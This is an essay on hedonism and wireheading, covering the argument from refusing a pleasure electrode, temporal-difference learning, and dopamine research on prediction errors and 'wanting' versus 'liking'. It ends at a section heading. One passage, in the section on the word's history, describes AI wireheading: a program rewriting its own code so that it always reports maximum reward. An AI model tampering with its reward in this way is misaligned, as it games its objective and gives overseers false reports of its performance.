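# Hedonism, Wireheading and the Gap Between Human Behaviour and the Brain's Reinforcement Signals

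## What is wireheading, and what does refusing it seem to show?

Wireheading means producing the brain's reward signal directly, with an electrode or a drug, instead of obtaining the food, company or success that normally sets it off. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into certain parts of their own brains, and physicians later tried similar electrodes in human patients. Philosophers mostly discuss an idealised version, in which a surgeon offers to implant an electrode that gives a person the greatest pleasure a brain can feel, without pause or side effects, for the rest of a long life. The person would give up everything else, including raising a child or finishing a book, and many people who hear the offer say they would refuse it.

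Their refusal matters because of an old and plausible theory called psychological hedonism, which holds that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are the only things people want for their own sake. (Ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good, is a different claim, and a person can hold either without the other.) If psychological hedonism is true, the electrode seems to offer people more of what they want than anything else could. A more recent, related theory holds that people ultimately want the signal that trains the brain, rather than the feeling of pleasure. The refusal seems to count against both theories, but how strongly depends on distinctions that casual talk of "reward" blurs.

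### The word and its history

The idea reached a wide public through the American science-fiction writer Larry Niven. His novella "The Organleggers" appeared in *Galaxy* magazine in January 1969 and was later republished as "Death by Ecstasy". In the opening pages, which AbeBooks reproduces, the police find a former asteroid miner named Owen Jennison starved to death in his armchair, grinning, with a cord running from a small cylinder in the top of his head to a wall socket. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), people in Niven's world who have the cylinder installed know they will become addicted, so others blame them for what happens. Jennison's old friend, a detective, cannot believe that he chose to die this way, and so suspects murder.

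Reference works often credit the word "wirehead" to this story, but the attribution is doubtful. In the opening, Niven calls the man a "current addict" and the device a "droud". A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed the rest of the story and found only "current addiction", but came across "wirehead" in Niven's 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". Contributors to the thread also pointed to earlier fiction with the same device, including a 1959 story by Cordwainer Smith. It is safer to say that Niven made the idea famous in 1969 and was using the word within a few years.

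The word later took on other meanings. Programmers use *wirehead* for a person skilled with communications hardware, a sense that the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, tentatively traces to science fiction. AI researchers call it wireheading when a machine tampers with its own reward. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on animals and machines, defines wireheading as faking reward signals, and gives the example of a program that could rewrite the part of its source code that reports reward, so that it always reports the maximum. He also passes on a friend's suggestion that junk food and video games are moving whole societies in that direction. That stretches the term a long way, because a sweet drink still works through the tongue, which an electrode bypasses.

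### Pleasure, reward, reinforcement and goals

Suppose Marta buys a cinnamon bun from a bakery she has never tried. When the sugar reaches her tongue, her brain registers it as good without having to learn that it is. This innate evaluation is the reward signal, written r. Marta also enjoys the bun. Her enjoyment is pleasure, the felt goodness of an experience. A brain could conceivably register sugar as good without any such feeling.

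Before the first bite Marta had some expectation of how good the bun would be. A learner's stored prediction of future reward from a situation is its value estimate, written V. Say that V stood at 4 on an arbitrary scale and that r came in at 10. The difference is the prediction error, written δ:

δ = r − V = 10 − 4 = 6

Her brain then moves the estimate part of the way towards the outcome. If it moves halfway each time, the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. The next bun produces an error of 3 and lifts the estimate to 8.5, and after a few weeks the error is close to zero. Unexpected good news about a future reward also produces an error, as when Marta smells baking on a street where she expected nothing. Her policy, the rule by which a learner picks actions in situations, has changed too, and she now turns left at the corner where she used to walk straight on.

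Rules of this kind go back to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. In that model, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning*, the gap between predicted and obtained outcomes is the teaching signal that updates the estimates. "Reinforcement signal" is a more general term for whatever in the brain changes what the brain learns. The leading candidate is a prediction error carried by dopamine neurons, because experiments in the 1990s, as Starkweather and Uchida recount, found that the activity of those neurons closely matched the error term in a learning algorithm from computer science.

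Marta's bun shows why reward and reinforcement should be treated separately. After two months the sugar still registers at 10, but δ is almost zero because she now expects it. Someone who wanted r could go on eating the same bun for ever, but would need a steady supply of pleasant surprises if they wanted δ instead. Pleasure needs separate treatment too. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) lists learning, approach, choices and emotions among the effects of rewards. Of these, he links only learning to prediction errors. He adds that emotions are difficult to investigate in animals, so a recording from a monkey's dopamine neurons does not by itself show what the monkey feels.

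The last term to define is an ultimate goal, which is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. On Fridays Marta buys a second bun for her daughter. If she wants her daughter to be happy, and would want it just as much even if she never heard how the girl was doing, then her daughter's happiness is one of her ultimate goals. Pleasure, r and δ are all events inside Marta's head, and so is her desire for her daughter's happiness, but the happiness itself is not. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish a desire, which is always in a brain, from the thing desired, which need not be.

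### Three claims about what people want

With these terms in place, it is possible to separate three claims that often pass for one.

- Claim A: people ultimately want only pleasure.
- Claim B: what people ultimately want is the brain's signal, whether that means r or δ.
- Claim C: the signal shaped what people want.

Claim A is psychological hedonism. Claim B uses terms from neuroscience, and a person can believe it while thinking that pleasure is irrelevant. Claim C is about how Marta came to have her desires, and it doesn't settle what those desires are for. Sugar trained her to turn left at the corner, and the warmth of holding a baby may have helped make her care about her daughter, but it doesn't follow that she cares about her daughter for the sake of warmth.

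Evolution offers a parallel, because it shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. Natural selection shaped human motives according to how well they spread genes, but hardly anyone aims to spread their genes. Tomasik says he does not care intrinsically about propagating his, and he describes people as executing the adaptations they happen to have instead of maximising their fitness.

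Refusing the electrode is therefore evidence against claims A and B, but not against C. If Marta's brain learned to care about her daughter years before she was offered the surgery, she will judge the electrode partly by how it would affect her daughter, and she may well refuse. The AI researcher Alex Turner has built a general argument about learners on this idea. But the refusal is not much evidence for claim C either, because a person whose goals came directly from her genes, or from careful moral reflection, would also refuse.

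### The argument from refusal

Laid out in steps, the argument against claim B runs as follows.

1. A person whose only ultimate goal was the signal, and who believed that the electrode would give her more of it than any other life could, would accept the electrode.
2. Many people believe this about the electrode and refuse it.
3. So the signal is not the only ultimate goal of those people.

The same steps count against claim A if "pleasure" replaces "the signal". The logic is sound, and because psychological hedonism is a claim about everybody, one sincere and well-informed refusal would refute it, even if other people accepted the electrode.

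Because the conclusion contains the word "only", it still allows pleasure to be one of a person's ultimate goals, even the weightiest. Tomasik writes a parent's goals as a weighted sum, in which the parent's own happiness counts fully and each of two children's happiness counts half. Suppose the parent's happiness is now 10 and each child's is 12, which makes 10 + 6 + 6 = 22. The machine would raise the parent's happiness to 20, but with nobody to look after the children, theirs would fall to 1 each, for a total of 21. The parent refuses, even though she gives her own happiness twice the weight of either child's. If the machine offered her 30, she would accept. Someone who would refuse however strong the pleasure was must either value extra pleasure less and less or have some commitment that no amount of pleasure can outweigh.

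Tomasik thinks people refuse because the machine would serve only the part of their goals that concerns their own happiness and neglect the rest. He also notes that the parent would have no complaint once connected, because the machine in his version makes her believe that her family and the whole world are perfectly happy. The machine is therefore a bad choice by the goals she has now, even though she would report near-total satisfaction afterwards. An agent that picked its actions by the reward it would later report would connect itself at once, so people who refuse are evidently not choosing that way. Tomasik offers this as speculation that experience with real AI systems might overturn, but it seems right as a description of what the refusers say they are doing.

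The argument takes these refusals at face value, which assumes that people believe the offer. A person may agree to ignore infections and power cuts but still picture them, and the word "machine" can suggest something like a morphine pump. Anyone with that picture in mind is refusing a worse deal than the one described. Claim B faces a further difficulty, because most people have no beliefs about prediction errors. A man who wants only water might refuse a glass labelled H₂O if he had never learned any chemistry, and a person could conceivably want the signal without recognising it under that name. The argument is therefore stronger for pleasure, which everyone can recognise, than for the signal.

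The argument also relies on a hypothetical answer as a guide to a real choice. Refusing an imaginary operation has no consequences, and it makes a person sound serious. Many people have lost months to a computer game even though they would never have agreed to do so in advance.

The refusal also has to come from the person's goals, not from a quirk in how people choose. Most people favour the life they already have, whatever its merits, and that alone could produce many refusals. A person may also refuse because the thought of lying wired up while their children grow up elsewhere is so unpleasant now. Someone whose present feelings guide their choices could refuse for this reason and still care only about feelings.

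The last and strangest assumption is that the part of a person that refuses wireheading represents the whole person. Tomasik uses Freud's division of the mind to describe three layers of motivation: an unconscious layer hard-wired for pleasure, a conscious one that plans for long-term selfish reward, and another that brings in altruism and other values. These layers conflict. If people's answers to philosophers' questions come from the third layer, a firm refusal is good evidence about that layer but doesn't reliably show how the other two would lead someone to act with a wireheading lever within reach.

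### Muehlhauser's two steps

Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on rationality and AI, published the clearest short statement of the case in 2011. He was arguing against people who told him that the desire for pleasure motivates all human action, and against people who thought that a superintelligent machine would be safe if its builders programmed it to maximise pleasure.

Muehlhauser starts with a variation on the experience machine, a device that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 and that gives its user any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank. In Muehlhauser's version, a team of scientists connects a person's brain to a source of "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launches person and machine into deep space at close to the speed of light. These details are meant to rule out refusing for fear that so much pleasure might kill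 the person or that someone might disconnect the machine. Muehlhauser reports that most people still say no, and start to see that they want things besides pleasure, such as a trip to Costa Rica or success for the people they love.

Muehlhauser concedes that such intuitions can mislead people about their own desires, so he also draws on neuroscience. The brain pathways for "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, are distinct from those for "liking", the hedonic reaction, though the two overlap considerably. Dopamine largely drives "wanting" and is not necessary for "liking". He argues that the overlap explains why people so easily conclude that they want only pleasure, since they usually enjoy getting what they wanted.

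The two steps support slightly different conclusions. A smoker who has come to hate cigarettes and lights one anyway feels a pull towards something that, on reflection, she does not want for its own sake. Cases like hers count against the view that pleasure drives all behaviour, which the first group of Muehlhauser's opponents held. They are much weaker evidence about ultimate goals, because a pull of that kind may not be a goal at all. A defender of claim B can also accept all the findings and reply that the scientists' machine should supply the dopamine signal as well as the pleasure.

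## What do dopamine neurons signal?

The scientists would have to know what dopamine neurons signal before they could build a machine that supplies that signal. The standard view is still that these neurons signal the prediction error computed by an algorithm called temporal-difference learning.

### Temporal-difference learning

The rule that tracked Marta's buns compares one outcome with one expectation. It takes no account of time, so it cannot explain why the smell of baking produces an error before any sugar reaches her tongue. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, developed an algorithm that can, because it corrects its predictions from moment to moment. The learner passes through a series of situations, called states. Each time it moves from one state, s, to the next, s′, it computes:

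δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that arrives during the step, V(s) is the value estimate for the state the learner has just left, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has reached. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), which lowers the estimate if δ is negative. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each error moves the estimate, and was 0.5 in the bakery example.

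V(s) is meant to predict the sum of all future rewards. A learner that waited for all of them before correcting V(s) would have to remember every state it had passed through. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) explains that δ removes the need to wait, because V(s′) stands in for the rewards that have not yet arrived. It gives the example of a rat in a maze that reaches a dead end many steps after a wrong turn. Working out which earlier action to blame is the problem of credit assignment. A rat that learns by temporal differences first lowers its estimate for the corridor next to the dead end, then for the corridor before that, and so on back to the wrong turn.

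Suppose a monkey hears a tone at unpredictable moments and receives a drop of juice shortly after each one. Let r = 1 for the juice, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The value estimate before the tone stays at 0, since nothing warns the monkey that a tone is coming. V(tone) also starts at 0, so on the first trial the tone produces no error. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises V(tone) to 0.5. On the second trial the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises V(tone) to 0.75, and so on.

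| Trial | V(tone) at the start | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After full learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After full learning, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The error moves from the juice to the tone as the monkey learns. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at the time it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

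### Recordings from monkeys

Dopamine neurons are in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send long fibres to the striatum and the frontal cortex. From the 1980s, Wolfram Schultz and his collaborators recorded single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. The neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or when fruit juice reached its mouth, and the burst was much the same for both rewards. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not cause this burst.

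In one task the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. Schultz and colleagues describe three patterns, which match the rows of the table:

- Before the monkey had learned the task, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice.
- After several days of training they fired at the light, and the juice no longer had any effect.
- When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment when the juice was due.

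The drop in firing came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger it, so the brain must have kept track of when the juice should arrive. In a related experiment that the paper mentions, juice that came half a second early or late made the neurons fire again, although the monkey fully expected to get it.

If these neurons signalled reward, they would have kept firing in response to the juice for as long as the monkey liked it. They stopped, so they do not carry r, and δ is the obvious candidate. In *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015) varied the time at which mice expected a reward and concluded that dopamine neurons subtract the expected reward from the actual one, which supports the minus sign in the formula.

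A sizeable minority of the neurons did not respond this way. Schultz and colleagues put the share that did at 55 to 80 per cent. They give this figure after describing the bursts to rewards and novel objects but before describing the shift from juice to light, so it may not cover the shift. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), a review, applies it to all three patterns.

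### Does the dopamine do the teaching?

The recordings show that dopamine rises and falls with the error, but something else could be driving the learning. To test whether dopamine drives it, an experimenter has to take a situation in which an animal would normally learn nothing and add only dopamine.

Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s demonstrated an effect called blocking. For example, an experimenter teaches a rat that a sound predicts food, then presents a light together with the sound before the food. When the rat later sees the light alone, it responds little to it, even though food followed the light every time. Prediction errors explain this result. The sound already predicted the food, so the food produced no error and the rat had nothing to learn about the light.

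Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, first reproduced blocking with sugar water as the reward. They then repeated the procedure in rats whose dopamine neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, so they could make the neurons fire with a laser through an implanted fibre. For four days, whenever a rat collected the sugar water during the combined sound and light, a one-second train of laser pulses activated its dopamine neurons. This created an artificial prediction error when the brain would otherwise have produced none.

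When the light came on alone a day later, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar port than two control groups. One control group had the same laser treatment but lacked the light-sensitive protein. The other had the protein but received the pulses between trials, so dopamine at the wrong time was not enough. The difference was clear on the first of three test trials, but the difference averaged over all three fell just short of statistical significance.

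In a second set of experiments, the team replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing. Rats normally stop visiting the port after that. If the laser activated their dopamine neurons when the sugar would have come, they kept visiting much more than the controls did, though less than they had before. Some of the difference lasted into the next day, when the laser was off.

To test whether the laser simply made the sugar water more rewarding, the experimenters gave rats two flavours that they liked equally and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank one of them. When later given a free choice, the rats showed no preference for that flavour. In a study covered by the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, however, monkeys came to prefer a picture that preceded juice plus stimulation. Temporal-difference learning could explain both results,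 because an artificial prediction error, δ, raises the predicted value, V, of the preceding cue without changing the drink's reward, r.

### What the errors add up to

The last column of the table shows a general fact about the algorithm. Take an episode that starts in state s₀, passes through s₁ and s₂, and then ends, so that no further reward is possible and the final value is 0. With γ = 1 the three errors are:

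δ₁ = r₁ + V(s₁) − V(s₀)

δ₂ = r₂ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)

δ₃ = r₃ + 0 − V(s₂)

When one adds them up, V(s₁) and V(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) − V(s₀)

The same cancellation works for any number of steps, so the errors over an episode sum to the total reward minus the value the learner expected at the start. If γ is below 1, this holds once each error and each reward is discounted by how late it comes. The value estimates need not be accurate, as long as they do not change during the episode.

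The monkey's expected value before the tone, V(s₀), was 0, so the errors summed to the whole reward. If the monkey had known from the outset that juice was coming, V(s₀) would have been 1 and the errors would have summed to zero, as they do for any fully predicted reward, however large.

Within a single episode, pursuing δ and pursuing r favour the same course of action. V(s₀) is already fixed when the episode starts, so whichever course brings the most reward also brings the largest sum of errors. Over many episodes the two pursuits can diverge, because today's reward raises tomorrow's expectation. Marta's errors at the bakery ran 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and they will never total more than 12, however many buns she eats. Her reward signal is 10 each time, which adds up to 1,000 after a hundred buns.

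To get an error of 6 from every bun, she would need each one to be 3 points better than the last. She could also try to keep her expectations low, perhaps by moving to a new town every month or taking a drug that made her forget the bakery. A person who wanted r would have no reason to do any of this. Claim B therefore covers two aims that would lead to different lives, and few people seem to follow either consistently.

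The distinction also affects what the electrode would do, so a philosopher who offers "the reward signal" needs to specify which kind of electrode is meant. In the algorithm, r is an input and δ is an output, and Schultz and colleagues suggest that information about reward converges on the dopamine neurons, which then broadcast the error. If current applied before that point imitated sugar on the tongue, it would raise r. The brain would learn to expect it, and the dopamine response would fade although the current continued. Current that forced the dopamine neurons to fire, whatever the brain expected, would produce an error that learning could not cancel, and the estimated value of using the electrode would rise with every use. David Redish based a 2004 model of drug addiction on this second possibility.

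Schultz and colleagues also give δ a role in choosing actions. They simulated a simple creature in an arena with blue, green and red blocks, where blue held the most reward and red the least. After training, the creature looks from one spot to another. If the second view contains more blue, its value is higher, δ is positive, and the creature can move that way. The creature is comparing places in the arena, and δ is the result of that comparison. It stores only three numbers, one for each colour, and none of them stands for δ, although an observer could describe the creature as seeking positive errors.

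### Ramps and neurons that differ

Neuroscientists have repeated the basic finding across species and recording methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa call it one of the most replicated in the field. They also expect that the temporal-difference account will soon need large improvements, or that researchers will abandon it. The evidence for this matters to claim B, which requires a signal, preferably a single quantity, that a person could try to get more of.

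Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 finding by Mark Howe and colleagues that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. An error signal should stay flat during the approach. One explanation is that the ramp reflects value or motivation, which would mean that dopamine signals more than one quantity. Samuel Gershman replied in 2014 that errors can produce a ramp if the brain's measure of closeness to the goal rises more and more steeply as the animal gets nearer.

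For example, suppose the value estimates on the way to a reward of 7 are 1, 2, 4 and 7. With γ = 1, the errors between them are 1, 2 and 3, which form a ramp, and the reward itself produces no error. Ordinary learning would remove the ramp by raising the early estimates towards 7, so the explanation works only if the way the brain represents distance preserves the curve in the estimates. This also matters for the argument about Marta, because if the ramp survives learning, a familiar walk to a familiar bakery still releases dopamine, and someone who wanted dopamine could get a modest amount from routine.

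Differences between dopamine neurons are stronger evidence against a single signal. Schultz and colleagues noted in 1997 that broadcasting one number could not be enough, because a learner that knew only that things had gone better than expected might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, later work showed that dopamine neurons with different targets have different activity patterns, many of which look nothing like reward prediction errors. The prediction-error pattern is clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Several groups now propose that the brain keeps several value estimates in parallel, each with its own error.

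In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) followed such differences through weeks of learning. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel one way when a pattern appeared on the left of a screen and the other way when it appeared on the right, with a drop of water for each correct choice. Thirty mice learned the task, typically taking 19 days to get 70 per cent of trials right. Some used both sides of the screen, but others attended to only one, for example making the left choice when the pattern was on the left and the right choice when it was not. This works just as well, because the pattern appears on one side or the other in all but a few blank trials.

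In the mice that used the pattern on only one side, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose when the pattern appeared on that side but not on the other, even on days when they were equally accurate on both. Water after a pattern on the neglected side still caused a large response. A prediction error computed from everything that predicted the water would have been small whichever side the pattern appeared on. In the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum, dopamine hardly responded to the water in the first days of training. Altering dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum with light changed only some of the links between patterns and choices, and the effects differed from those of actual reward.

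If this is right, a mouse has several prediction errors at once, each depending on which part of the task its circuit has learned. A person trying to maximise "the" error would have to decide which to count, or how to weight them. Claim B could still be true of some weighted total, but these experiments don't determine the weights.

The expectation that enters δ can also involve inference, not just a stored number. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) gave five mice a choice between two ports. One port gave water three times in four and the other never did, and the two swapped roles without warning after 7 to 23 rewards. The mice switched ports after about two and a half attempts, whereas a simple learner would gradually lower its estimate for the old port and discover the new one by trial. Models in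 which the animal infers how likely each port is to be the rewarded one predicted both the mice's choices and their dopamine better than models without such inference. δ is still a single number in this account, but it depends on what the mouse believes about the world, so new information can change the next error even when the water stays the same.

### Looking backwards for causes

A more radical proposal abandons the forward-looking prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a tone comes before nine out of ten drops of juice, but tones fill only a tenth of the session. That is far more often than chance would predict, so the tone is a good candidate for the cause. On this account, dopamine release helps the animal learn such causal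 links. The team compared the two theories in eight tests and reported that the results in every animal contradicted temporal-difference learning and agreed with their own algorithm.

The dispute is still open. Dudhabhate and Costa list causal inference among several current alternatives, along with theories that dopamine tracks how much an event stands out, or errors about things other than value. If the causal account were correct, the sum-of-errors argument would no longer describe dopamine, and "more of the signal" would mean more events whose causes are worth learning. It is hard to see why anyone would want that for its own sake, although a curious person might for a while.

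### Learning without reward

The theories discussed so far connect dopamine mainly with rewards. Sensory preconditioning experiments remove reward from the initial learning phase. A rat first encounters two neutral cues, A and then B, without food. Later, B comes before food. If the rat then looks for food when it encounters A, it must have learned in the first phase that A leads to B.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in 14 rats during that first stage. Each rat met the pairs A then B, and C then D. Dopamine rose at the start of every cue, and this response shrank with repetition. Fading novelty could explain that, but not why the response shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict. In five further rats, they then reversed the order, and the response to B and D returned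 at once when those cues came first. In another six, they swapped the partners, so that A led to D and C led to B, and the response returned again. The rats evidently expected a particular cue, and dopamine rose when a different one appeared, although neither cue had ever been linked to food.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats dopamine as the brain's measure of how well things are going, because a burst may mean that things are better than expected or only that an unexpected light has come on. The formula for δ contains r and V but no term for a surprise that is neither good nor bad. Someone who pursued this broader signal would seek out unfamiliar noises as eagerly as unexpected food.

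In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) combined preconditioning with blocking to test whether a dopamine burst makes the things that come before it attractive. Rats first learned that one cue, A, led to another, X. Then A and a new cue, C, came together before X. Because A already predicted X, the rats would normally have learned nothing about C, but the experimenters used a laser to make the dopamine neurons fire for a second as X began. They also paired A with another new cue, D, before X, but on those trials they turned on the laser only two or three minutes later. Finally, the rats got sugar pellets after X.

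The stimulated rats looked for food during C more than during D, so the burst had taught them that C led to X. In a standard test of whether a cue has become worth having in itself, the experimenters also gave the rats two levers, one that switched on C for two seconds and one that did the same for D. *Model-free* learning is supposed to attach a stored value directly to a cue. *Preconditioned cues have no value* contrasts this with *model-based* behaviour, which works out a cue's value from a map of what leads to what. The rats pressed both levers at the same low rate, though they did press for X, which had come directly before food. A second experiment, with 14 stimulated rats and more frequent bursts, again produced no pressing for the cue that had preceded the dopamine.

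Groups of eight and fourteen rats are small for showing that an effect is absent. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by extra dopamine, although those monkeys also got juice. Still, the rat result supports part of claim C unusually directly. The dopamine burst changed what the rats knew about the world without making them want the cue that came before it, so even a rat can be trained by a signal without coming to want what the signal marks.

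Yet when Sharpe and colleagues later gave the rats a lever that stimulated the same dopamine neurons, the rats pressed it. The researchers warn that dopamine bursts may act outside their normal function when the bursts do not fall between two events that the animal is learning to connect. An electrode that works on demand delivers bursts of this kind.

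## Is the brain's reinforcement signal the same as pleasure?

Much of the evidence against the idea that a burst of dopamine feels good comes from Kent Berridge, a University of Michigan psychologist who once believed it and was trying to confirm it. The idea is the obvious explanation for the rats' lever-pressing. Most neuroscientists accepted it in the 1980s, and popular writing still treats dopamine as the pleasure chemical. If it is right, claims A and B are nearly the same, because a person who wanted pleasure and a person who wanted the dopamine signal would ask for the same operation.

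### The anhedonia hypothesis

The neuroscientist Roy Wise was the best-known defender of the older view. Berridge's 2018 review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, quotes his suggestion that dopamine signals are "translated into the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". In 1982 Wise made the converse claim that drugs that block dopamine receptors take the pleasure out of food and every other reward. He called this the anhedonia hypothesis, after the term for the inability to feel pleasure.

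Wise relied on how animals behave on dopamine blockers. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing if the food stops coming. A rat on a dopamine blocker does the same even though the food still comes, as if the food were no longer enjoyable.

But an animal may stop working for something it still enjoys. Around 1990 John Salamone pointed out that the drugged animals did not behave exactly like animals whose food had stopped coming. Mildly or moderately suppressing dopamine often made them work less for a reward without making them consume less of it. Jaak Panksepp, another early doubter, thought dopamine energised an animal's search for an expected reward, though he also thought it played some part in pleasure. To settle the matter, researchers needed a measure of enjoyment that did not depend on an animal's willingness to work.

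### Reading enjoyment from the face

Berridge used a method called taste reactivity. An experimenter puts a little liquid directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get it, and then counts its mouth and head movements. Sugar makes rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues rhythmically, while bitter liquids make them gape and shake their heads. Monkeys, apes and day-old human babies react in much the same way, and parents use these faces to judge what a baby enjoys.

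Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, use "liking" in quotation marks for the measurable reaction and the word without quotation marks for conscious enjoyment. They distinguish "wanting", which they also call incentive salience, from conscious wanting in the same way.

The method assumes that a rat's facial movements show how much the rat likes a taste. It is reasonable to worry that they are just reflexes, because their basic circuits are in the brainstem, but Berridge and Kringelbach reply that the forebrain controls them. A hungry rat licks its lips more at sugar than a full one does, and a rat that has learned to avoid a sweet taste will gape at it. Salt provides the best parallel with human feeling. Very salty water makes rats gape and people complain, but when their bodies are short of salt, rats lick their lips at it and people say it tastes good.

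Applying the results to other pleasures assumes that the brain handles the taste of sugar much as it handles music or the company of friends. Brain scans give this some support, since food, sex, drugs, music and loved ones all activate overlapping regions. But scans cannot show which activity causes the pleasure, and they may miss small differences. The method does not depend on the rat feeling anything. Berridge and Kringelbach think that conscious pleasure may need additional brain mechanisms, so even a perfect measure of "liking" would not show what a rat experiences.

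### Taking dopamine away and adding it

Berridge expected dopamine blockers to reduce lip-licking, but they did not. He and his colleagues then injected rats' brains with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did.

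Two further tests showed that the reaction could still change. When the experimenters trained the damaged rats to dislike a sweet taste, the rats began to gape at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine made them lick their lips more at a different sweet taste. The rats could still register that a taste had become better or worse, but they did nothing to obtain good tastes.

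Raising dopamine increases effort but not "liking". Muehlhauser's post, *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, cites studies in which mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder than normal mice for sweet food and were harder to distract, but showed no stronger "liking" when they got it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, reports that animals with too many D2 dopamine receptors were less willing to work for a reward but "liked" it normally.

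In a 2009 experiment that Muehlhauser cites, Amy Tindell and colleagues depleted rats of salt for the first time in their lives. Neurons that track "wanting" then responded to concentrated salt at the first encounter, though the rats had only ever found it unpleasant. In 2013 Berridge and Mike Robinson found a matching change in behaviour. Their rats had learned to back away from a lever that announced a squirt of intensely salty water. Once depleted of salt, the rats ran up to the lever and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in that state.

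A stored value estimate cannot explain this. The rats had learned from every earlier encounter that the lever led to something nasty, so V for the lever was negative, and no new outcome had corrected it. Their brains must have combined what the lever predicted with what their bodies now needed, so "wanting" is not just a memory of past pleasure.

"Wanting" may still be the wrong word for what dopamine provides. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, a 2012 review, Salamone found that changing an animal's dopamine does not change which food it prefers when the food takes little or no work to get. Dopamine matters when the better food takes more work. On this reading, dopamine governs how much effort an animal will make, and the damaged rats may have preferred sugar as much as ever but been unable to rouse themselves to get it. The animal experiments do not clearly distinguish a loss of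 wanting from a loss of energy, though people given dopamine-suppressing treatments report that they want things less, which a loss of energy alone would not explain.

These findings also complicate the idea that dopamine drives learning. *Dopamine in the Brain*, another review, describes how Siobhan Robinson and colleagues tested mice that were genetically unable to make dopamine in a T-shaped maze. The researchers gave them caffeine to make them active, and the mice learned where the food was. They showed what they had learned on a later day, when the researchers gave them levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. The team concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

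The laser experiments showed that a well-timed burst of dopamine can cause learning. Together, the two results suggest that the brain has more than one way to learn about food. Dopamine could also both correct the brain's predictions and make cues attractive, and neither role requires it to produce pleasure.

### Hedonic hotspots

If dopamine does not produce "liking", the best candidate is the action of the brain's own opioids (chemicals that act on the same receptors as morphine) in a few small areas that Berridge and his colleagues call hedonic hotspots. In rats, they have found hotspots in the nucleus accumbens, the nearby ventral pallidum and the prefrontal cortex.

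To map these hotspots, researchers inject a tiny amount of an opioid drug at one point in a rat's brain, give the rat sugar and count its "liking" reactions. Inside the hotspot of the nucleus accumbens, the drug increased these reactions by more than 200 per cent. Further back in the same structure, it cut them by half. Drugs acting on each of the three main types of opioid receptor produced much the same map. Where a drug acts therefore matters as much as which drug it is, and flooding the whole region with opioids might raise and lower pleasure at the same time.

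The systems for "wanting" are large and robust, while Berridge describes the pleasure hotspots as a smaller and more fragile network. Nobody has mapped these hotspots in people the way they have been mapped in rats, and the human hotspots in Berridge and Kringelbach's diagrams are extrapolated from rats. The strongest evidence from human scans is for a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where activity closely follows reported pleasure, but the scans do not show that this region generates the pleasure.

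### What people report

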